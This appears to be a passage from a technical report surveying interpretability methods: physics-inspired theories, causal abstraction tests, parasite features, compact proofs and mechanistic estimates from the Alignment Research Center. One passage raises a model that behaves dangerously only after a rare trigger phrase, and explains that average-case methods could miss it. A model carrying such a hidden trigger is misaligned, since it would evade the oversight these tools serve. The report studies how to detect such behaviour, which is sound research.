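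Suppose each ReLU layer has n inputs, no biases, and random weights with mean zero and variance v/n. ReLU removes the negative half of the inputs, so on average each layer multiplies the signal's mean square by v/2:

| v | Factor per layer | Factor after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 0.000001 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | about 3,300 |

At initialization, the signal in a deep network almost vanishes by the output when v = 1 and grows out of control when v = 3, which is useful to know when choosing the initial weights. Similar calculations distinguish an ordered phase, in which different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, from a chaotic phase, in which small differences grow.

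Other wide-network theories also cover training. If the layers are wide enough and the weights have the right scale, small changes to each weight can change the output a lot. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples, in which each example's contribution depends on how similar it is to the new input. The function that measures this similarity is called the neural tangent kernel.

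This description is exact in the limit of infinite width, but it assumes that the network learns no new features. The circles that Nanda and colleagues found in their modular addition network formed during training, so a theory with fixed features can't explain them. Other theories of wide networks allow features to change. Researchers also use averages over random weights as a starting point for mechanistic estimates, which are estimates of a network's behaviour deduced from its weights.

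### Zooming out with renormalization

Renormalization is a method for finding which details of a system matter at larger scales. A physicist removes the finest details, works out the couplings between the remaining parts, and repeats.

In the simplest case, a long chain of spins with couplings of 1 between neighbours, the physicist sums out every second spin. Each removed spin acts on its two neighbours like a hidden unit with two weights of 1, so summing it out leaves a coupling of 0.66 between them. Repeating the step gives 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.01. Spins that are far apart in the chain are therefore almost independent. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks in this way and relevant if it grows. The chain's couplings still link only neighbours after each step, but in most systems each step creates new kinds of coupling, and the physicist has to drop some of them.

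In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using this framework for AI safety. Many interpretability tools leave out details without estimating how much those details could affect the result. The researchers want tools that would calculate an upper limit on that effect, or at least give a warning when the details can't safely be ignored. In this report's terms, such tools would provide a simplification with a known error.

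One example is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing, so the size of the dictionary works a little like the resolution in renormalization. But the right scale is harder to choose for a language model than for a magnet, where it is obviously the distance between atoms. Candidates for a language model include the length of text and the strength of different patterns in its activations, and Greenspan and colleagues warn that the wrong choice could produce a cryptic description. They offer a research agenda, not a working tool, and don't claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict sense.

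More specific proposals need stronger assumptions. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) treats training as renormalization of the data. It assumes that the network is fully connected, that the data come from a particular family of distributions, and that training uses simulated annealing instead of the usual gradient descent.

Safety work also has to account for rare behavior, which physicists studying magnets seldom need to do. A model might behave dangerously only after one rare phrase, and a method that keeps what matters on average could discard that detail. Ruling this out would require a limit on the error for the worst input, because a limit on the average error could still miss it. Such a limit is the goal stated in the proposal's title, but nobody has yet established one for a language model.

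### Typical networks and the one in hand

Some of these results describe typical networks, and critics can object that safety depends on the particular network a company is about to release. This objection applies to Hopfield's storage limit, the error curve for factored attention and the theories of random weights. It doesn't apply to the couplings of a Boltzmann machine or the Hopfield form of attention, because those use a network's own weights.

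Physicists know that in a large system almost every example is close to the average. In the ReLU calculation, with 10,000 neurons in a layer, the mean square of the signal after one layer typically differs from its average over random networks by only about 2%. The theory therefore reliably predicts the size of the signal in one particular random network.

However, training makes a network unlike a typical random one, as the difference between Song and colleagues' trained and untrained models shows. They avoid this problem by measuring trained models directly, but their two measurements are almost identical for all eight models, which come from four institutions. We therefore can't learn much from those numbers about how the models differ, or whether one of them is dangerous.

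A better reply is to average over networks close to the one being studied. *Structural Inference* (2025) does this for small language models using susceptibility, a measure from physics of how much a system responds to a small push, such as how much a material's magnetization changes in a weak magnetic field. Susceptibility can be calculated from how the system fluctuates on its own, without pushing it. For example, a single free spin is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its variance is 1. This predicts that a field of 0.1 will raise the spin's average from 0 to about 0.1, and the exact value is 0.0997.

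For a language model, the fluctuations are small random changes to the weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) samples weights that still fit the data well, with a penalty for moving away from the trained ones. It then calculates how a quantity tied to one component, such as an attention head, varies with the loss on a particular token in a particular context. This estimates how the component would respond if the training data contained slightly more or less of that kind of text. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same relation to connect changes in the data to changes in the model's structure. In principle, engineers could use it to look for data that would change a component in the way they want.

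This is the best answer to the objection so far, because the average is centred on one network's trained weights. But it still averages over nearby weights, and it predicts only the response to small changes. Unlike a program, it doesn't recover the steps of a computation. Each susceptibility is also specific to a particular piece of text, so a researcher looking for behaviour that depends on a rare phrase would have to include that phrase in the text.

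## Testing a translation by intervention

Networks can produce the same outputs through different steps. Three networks that add a, b and c might begin with a + b, b + c and a + c respectively, and comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. To find out whether a network uses a + b, researchers have to change something inside it and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

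### Swapping a value between two inputs

Interchange interventions, which Gupta and colleagues used to train their test models, make such a change by copying in state from a run on another input. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network computes (a + b) + c and that a certain group of neurons holds a + b. She runs the network on one input, called the source, of 4, 5, 6 and records these neurons, which should hold 9. She then runs it on a second input, called the base, of 1, 2, 3, but overwrites the neurons with the recorded values. If the hypothesis is right, the later layers add 9 to 3 and the network outputs 12 instead of 6.

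An output of 12 doesn't settle the matter, however. Each source number is 3 larger than the base number it corresponds to, so replacing any two of them adds 6. If the neurons held b + c, the network would compute 1 + 11, which is also 12. Changing the source to 4, 5, 10 separates the two hypotheses:

| What the neurons really hold | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|
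| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps with varied inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables have matching changes inside the network, with the same effects. Let τ be the function that translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. Then for every network intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

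τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

Barbiero and colleagues' thermostat test requires the same agreement, but only for ordinary settings. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. A constructive causal abstraction does, because it assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable.

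Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. A small network adapted from theirs does the task for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

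ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let p be the sum of the first two neurons and q the sum of the other two. Each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The later layers compute ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99·(p + q)), and the answer is yes if the result is zero.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 0 both pairs match, so the result is 0 and the answer is yes. Replacing the values of the first two neurons with their values on a source input that begins 0, 1 makes p equal to 1, so the result becomes 0.01 and the answer changes to no. The algorithm also answers no, because its first pair now counts as different while its second pair still matches. The variable is stored across both neurons. Swapping only the first one would have changed nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs.

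### Searching for the right directions

Trained networks are seldom organized this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no such groups of neurons in a network trained on hierarchical equality, but did find the algorithm after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

A two-neuron example shows why a rotation can help. Suppose the first neuron holds (a + b) + c, which is also the output, and the second holds (a + b) − c. On the input 1, 2, 3 they hold 6 and 0, and on the source input 4, 5, 6 they hold 15 and 3. Swapping in the source's value for the first neuron gives an output of 15, swapping in the second gives 6, and swapping in both gives 15. No choice of neurons produces the predicted 12. But half the sum of the two neurons is a + b, and half their difference is c. If we replace the half-sum with the source's 9 and keep the half-difference at 3, the neurons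 become 12 and 6, and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable. The alignment map, which says which part of the activations stands for which variable, starts as an arbitrary rotation. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations into the new coordinates.
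2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
3. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights alone.

The researcher then measures interchange-intervention accuracy on new swaps. A high score shows that someone can control the network through these directions as if they were the algorithm's variable, but not that the network uses them this way when nobody intervenes.

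### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces neurons' values with their values from another input, chosen so that the output should not change if the hypothesis is true. For example, the hypothesis might be that certain neurons hold a + b in a network that computes a + b + c. On the input 1, 2, 3, a researcher can overwrite those neurons with their values from the input 0, 3, 8, because a + b is 3 in both cases. The output should stay at 6, but it would rise to 12 if the neurons held b + c instead.

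The researcher works backwards from the output. At each step, she chooses a random replacement from the inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their state from any random input. She then compares the scrubbed network's average loss with the original's.

If the loss barely rises, the details the hypothesis leaves out matter little on average for that data. But an average can hide rare errors, or errors that cancel out. A hypothesis can also pass because it rules out almost nothing. If the hypothesis is that some neurons depend on every detail of the input, only an identical input counts as equivalent, so the swap changes nothing and the hypothesis can't fail the test.

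### Any algorithm will do

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. A more flexible map could be useful because networks don't always store variables along straight lines. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a vector whose direction identifies the symbol and whose order of magnitude gives its position, so a rotation can't separate the symbol from its position.

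Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least for interventions that take their values from real inputs. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
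- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to have a place for each of the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions is very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

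The proof uses a map that gives every input its own value on every coordinate. This is possible because a real-valued coordinate has far more possible values than there are inputs. Each coordinate then determines the whole input, so any of them can represent a + b.

Suppose a researcher takes the value of that coordinate from the run on 4, 5, 6 and puts it into the run on 1, 2, 3. The coordinate now identifies 4, 5, 6, while the other coordinates still identify 1, 2, 3. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can send it to any unused activation. The map is defined to send it to an activation that the remaining layers turn into the output 12. The proof does this for every possible mixture, and repeats the construction layer by layer for algorithms with several steps.

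The map is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs. We could just as easily write one for b + c, so a perfect score gives no evidence about which sum the network uses.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that these maps exist, but not that anyone can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn them, using reversible neural networks as the maps.

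The first experiment used small networks trained on hierarchical equality, with lists of four numbers as the objects. With rotations, the match with the two-step algorithm was good in the first two layers and much worse in the third. With the flexible maps, the score was close to perfect in all three layers, so whether a researcher would conclude that the network has finished the two comparisons by the third layer depends on the choice of map. The most flexible map still scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

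The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should output "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, and it outputs the other person's name. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% for randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage of training.

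These maps also worked on sentences outside their training data, so they were more than a list of memorized sentences. But the test sentences used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers tested the maps on entirely new names, they could no longer find one that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, a failure that tests with the old names would not have revealed. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and a rotation did reasonably well.

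Some maps were also too hard to learn. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object and does everything else in a final step. On a trained network, the flexible map never scored much above 50% for this algorithm, about the level of guessing. On its own training data, it scored over 99% with 1,000 examples but under 55% with 1.28 million, so it could memorize a small training set but not a large one. Geiger and colleagues emphasize such failures and describe the maps as strikingly difficult to find. That is true of the copying algorithm, but the results on names show that a misleading map can be easy to find.

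Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A rotation may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while a very flexible map may find one that isn't there. They don't offer a general rule for choosing between the two kinds of map. Geiger and colleagues don't know of any variable in a pretrained large language model that researchers have found to need a non-linear map, which is a reason to start with linear ones.

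### Does a rock compute?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem, arguing that, on a naive view of computation, any physical system implements any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute. An automaton that checks whether the string abba has an even number of b's goes through the states even, even, odd, even, even. If we attach these labels in order to the rock's first five states, the rock goes through the same sequence.

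David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also match what the computation would have done in other circumstances. The labels don't specify what the rock would have done if the string had been abab. He also required different components of the computation to correspond to different parts of the system, with the same causal relations between them.

Causal abstraction states these requirements precisely. Geiger and colleagues consider Sutter and colleagues' theorem an even stronger triviality argument because it holds despite these requirements. The theorem requires a system that already solves the task, so it doesn't apply to the rock.

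One response is to allow only maps that are natural in some sense, or to require an independent account of what the network's states represent. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the result instead. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such implementation explains much.

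One example is a circuit that computes hierarchical equality in one step, directly from all four inputs. A separate component records whether the first pair matches, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. One can still define a variable for each pair by combining this component with the final answer, and the circuit then counts as running the two-step algorithm. But changing the variable for the first pair requires overwriting the unused component and also replacing the rule that computes the answer. Many people would say this circuit doesn't really use the two-step algorithm.

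According to Geiger and colleagues, such cases lack prediction. If we think a child uses the two-step algorithm to do the task with shapes and faces, we expect her to manage it with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well language models would do on new versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

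This seems the right standard for safety work, because an engineer wants to know what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, and an answer key doesn't cover those.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Limiting the search to linear maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Pythia-1B for a nonsensical rule that makes the verb singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman. No competent model of English follows this rule, yet they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's "gender" made the model prefer "are" to "is".

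A simplified case with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n determine the verb, which is plural if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n starts at −1. The map uses the coordinates

u = g and v = n − 2g

For "the man", u is −1 and v is 1. If we replace u with its value from "the woman", which is 1, and keep v at 1, then n = v + 2u becomes 3 and the verb becomes plural. Gender has no influence on n in the model. The map itself connects gender to n, because it uses a direction that separates the inputs to push the activations along an unrelated direction that changes the output.

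The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has one direction of each kind and the inputs are separated clearly enough along the first direction. A rotation is enough under stricter conditions.

The gender rule is implausible, but a parasite feature can also look plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1-8B does the same, then replacing its carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in this model, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map found one that controlled the answer well on held-out sums.

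Further checks suggested that the model doesn't use the carry information. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The researchers could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, although a real carry should change an answer only by 10.

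Researchers disagree about how serious such illusions are. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described swaps that work by activating a normally dormant direction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a swap can be faithful even if it passes through directions that later layers ignore. The objection to parasite features is different and harder to answer, because the map links two things that the model processes independently.

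### Several algorithms for one network

Even a careful search can find more than one explanation of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation on simple functions of yes-or-no variables. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal test for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

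Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In hierarchical equality, an algorithm with a variable for only the first pair is a coarser version of one with a variable for each pair, so both can be true. The ambiguity is a problem when the explanations contradict each other, as Chughtai and colleagues' explanation in terms of matrices and Stander and colleagues' explanation in terms of cosets did.

Sutter and colleagues' 2025 paper includes an experiment in which the right answer was known. The task was to decide whether (P and Q) or (Q and R) holds, where P, Q and R each say that two objects match. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" first. The other computes "P or R" and combines it with Q. These are equivalent in logic but have different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second:

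| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Score of that algorithm with a rotation | Score of the rival with a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | about 100% | about 75% |
| "P or R", Q | about 100% | about 65% |

With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared. With rotations, the researchers could identify the right algorithm, but only because they tested both. Someone who had tried only the wrong one might have taken 75% as a partial success.

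When two explanations do equally well, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend preferring the one that is simpler, predicts new data better, and is hard to vary. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. An answer key is easy to vary because anyone can change an entry to fit a new observation. But simplicity is a less reliable guide, because the networks in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiments behaved like the longer program.

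### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sometimes researchers only need to know whether two networks work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test this without stating the algorithm. The principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so the test samples them. It takes one of the two networks being compared and alters components that play no part in the behaviour, to make a variant with the same interpretation. It then checks whether the first network's activations are more similar to the variant's or to the second network's. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other. The test does the same starting from the second network, and repeats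 the whole procedure many times.

If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, giving a score close to 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

The experiment used six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. It compared 100 networks made for each program. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

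The team also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn about this task to one with 2.8 billion.

The test still depends on earlier work, because someone has to know which components don't matter before altering them. It also uses linear maps to measure similarity, so it relies on the same assumption about how networks store information as a search that uses rotations does.

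### A protocol

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm.

1. Write down the algorithm, the layer, the number of dimensions for each variable and the class of maps before running the search. Start with rotations. If they fail, the variable may still be there in another form, but trying a more flexible class means repeating all the checks below with that class.

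2. Run the same search, with the same data, on an untrained network of the same architecture. If it scores 95% there, a score of 97% on the trained network means very little.

3. Test the map on new content as well as new combinations of old content. For indirect object identification, this means names that never appeared while the map was training. Then look for failures on purpose, for instance with a third person in the sentence or a long gap between the names.

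4. Test rival algorithms on swaps for which they predict different outputs. Suppose the base is the sentence about Juana and Kristi, and the source is "Maria and Tom found a book. Maria gave it to". If the swapped part records whether the giver is the first or the second person, the answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". If it holds the recipient's name, the answer should change to "Tom". Include an absurd algorithm too, like the rule about gender and verbs. If that one passes, a pass by the preferred algorithm is weak evidence.

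5. Delete the directions that the map found, and compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. If the network does the task just as well without them, it probably wasn't using them, however well they control its output.

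## Measuring what a translation leaves unexplained

A hypothesis can pass every check in that protocol and still explain only part of a network. For example, it might correctly identify where the network stores a + b but not explain why 2% of the sums are wrong. Some researchers therefore grade an explanation by using it to deduce how accurate the network should be, then comparing that figure with the measured accuracy. If the two are far apart, or if the deduction takes as much work as trying every input, the explanation is incomplete.

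### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation into a program that computes a number from a network's weights. They prove that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, so running the program on a network gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. Because this general argument is short compared with the run, they measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

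A program that always returns zero is valid and takes almost no computation, but its guarantee is worthless. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but it is very slow and uses no explanation. A good explanation should make it possible to get a high guarantee with little computation.

The test task was max-of-K, in which a network returns the largest of K numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to test them all. The researchers trained 151 transformers on this task, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

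The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, so on the input 12, 50, 7, 31, practically all the attention goes to 50. The input 50, 49, 49, 49 is harder, because 50 gets only about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Four of them give an idea of the range:

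| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

The last column measures how much the proof treats as arbitrary. Brute force treats the network as a black box, so it has to cover 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total.

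The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force. It uses the fact that the network's answer hardly depends on the order of the numbers. It also checks only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the input 12, 50, 7, 31, these include 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. The proof shows that if the network handles the pure sequences correctly, with an allowance for the worst possible order, it also handles the original input correctly. It is called cubic because the computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

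The subcubic proofs also use how the head ranks and copies numbers. In the matrix that determines attention between tokens, one simple pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. A proof can treat that pattern exactly and bound the rest. Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter but gave lower guarantees.

### Small errors that add up

The guarantees fall because of what the explanation leaves out. For instance, a number's position slightly affects how much attention it gets. When Gross and colleagues set this effect to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. In causal scrubbing, that would be good evidence that the effect doesn't matter. But a proof has to hold on every input it counts as correct, so it must assume that the leftover parts take whatever values do the most damage.

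Suppose ten leftover parts can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are unrelated, the total shift is usually around 0.3, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for a shift of 1. With a thousand such parts, these figures become about 3 and 100. In a deep network, the errors of one layer also feed into the next.

The problem can be severe even in these one-layer networks. The last token has a direct route to the output, which bypasses the attention head and contributes almost nothing to the answer. One strategy that simplifies this route guarantees 63% accuracy, but a version that bounds the resulting errors using only a standard matrix method guarantees 0.0003%.

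A low guarantee is therefore hard to interpret. The explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but give no way to rule out an unlucky combination of small errors. But Gross and colleagues found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give better guarantees for the same length of proof. A failed proof can also expose a real gap in the explanation, as Wu and colleagues found with their account of group-operation networks.

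### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization, gives up the guarantee. It looks for mechanistic estimates, which researchers deduce from the weights without having to assume the worst case. If nothing suggests that ten small errors point the same way, researchers treat them as unrelated and expect them to mostly cancel out. This avoids the rapid growth of worst-case errors, but the estimate can be too high or too low.

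The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* contrasts such an estimate with one based on samples. Suppose a simple argument from a network's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero, because nothing known about the network's structure connects those inputs with the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, the center's researchers expect that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may return 1 only once it has that explanation.

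They grade an estimate in two ways. The first compares it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling N inputs takes N runs of the network and gives an average squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 runs typically give an estimated accuracy within about 0.7 percentage points of the true one. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation should be at least as accurate.

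The second method, surprise accounting, measures the remaining coincidence in bits. A check that was equally likely to pass or fail adds one bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ adds k bits. The total includes the surprising results that the explanation relies on and any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the explanation. Training selects unusual weights, so we should expect some coincidence. The center calls an understanding full if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

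### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of small networks for testing such methods, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. One is a recurrent network that takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and outputs the position of the second largest, which is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten weights: two for the input, four for the recurrence and four for the output.

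The researchers built a perfect version by hand. After it has read both numbers, its hidden neurons hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

It picks the first position if the first neuron is positive and the second position if the second neuron is positive. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so it correctly picks the first position.

The trained network is slightly off. Because it has no biases, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and the network is linear within each wedge. Its preference for the second position is

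a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ between wedges. This should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

In four of the six wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. In one of them, x₀ is positive and x₁ is larger than x₀. Since a₁ is also larger than a₀, the result is always negative. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. The network is perfect there only if a₀ equals a₁, and the trained values agree to about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048).

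The network therefore changes its answer along a line tilted slightly away from the correct one. The wrong answers lie in the two wedges between these lines. Each wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide, so together they span about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Reaching the same precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

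The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ nearly agree in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |

The estimate is almost exact, so its accuracy adds practically nothing to the total. The four bits in the second row are arguably unnecessary, because those comparisons follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, and leaving them out would give 36. The center's researchers think 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. They did not measure the optimization separately, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood depends on this judgement.

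This analysis is a small case of rewriting a ReLU network as a list of linear pieces. Such a list is still exact for deep networks, but it scores badly under surprise accounting. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, and checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain. Training can't have used more bits of optimization than the weights contain, so the list would leave far too much unexplained.

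### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every piece separately would be too crude even for a network this small, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several pieces at once. Their estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. They believe they more or less fully understand this network, but are less sure than for the smaller one.

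The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. Here the researchers worked out what some of the neurons do. Two of them, numbers 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. If the input begins 2, 5, 3, they hold approximately:

| Number just read | 2 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2: largest number before this one | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Neuron 4: how much this number raises the maximum | 2 | 3 | 0 |
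| Sum: largest number so far | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The explanation uses the fact that ReLU(a − b) + b is the larger of a and b. Three more neurons build on the first two, and some of them are based on the largest of all the numbers except one. This helps with the task because when the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. The researchers could build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that has such a feature for each of the ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

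The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons. The researchers' formulas for the first five are approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of them to neurons in the handmade network. They know a more accurate way to do the task than the trained network's, but they can't deduce from its weights why it is right 95.3% of the time.

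The Alignment Research Center has challenged readers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. One reader approximated the activations of four neurons well using the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another divided the neurons into groups and described how the hidden state spirals as the network processes its input. Both descriptions rely on patterns the readers observed by running the network, but a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those patterns from the weights.

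### The matching sampling principle

The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling. For every network architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ an explanation π, such that

average of (G's estimate − true average output)² ≤ ε² · (average variance of the output)

for any ε, using about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network. For a budget of 1,000 runs, ε² is 1/1,000, and the right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and nobody has to be able to read it.

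An earlier version of the principle had a loophole, because π could contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center closed it by adding a random context c to the network's input. The estimator now has to find the average output for each context, and its performance is averaged over all contexts. There are usually far too many contexts for π to contain all the answers.

The main argument for the principle is that large deviations need a reason. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it is too large to be chance, the circuit must have some structure that produces it, such as gates that share inputs, and π can describe that structure. The difference could also be chance if only the first ten bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their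 1,024 combinations. Then π only needs to record that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can try all 1,024 cases.

An explanation may exist but be impossible to find in practice, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds π alongside training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time.

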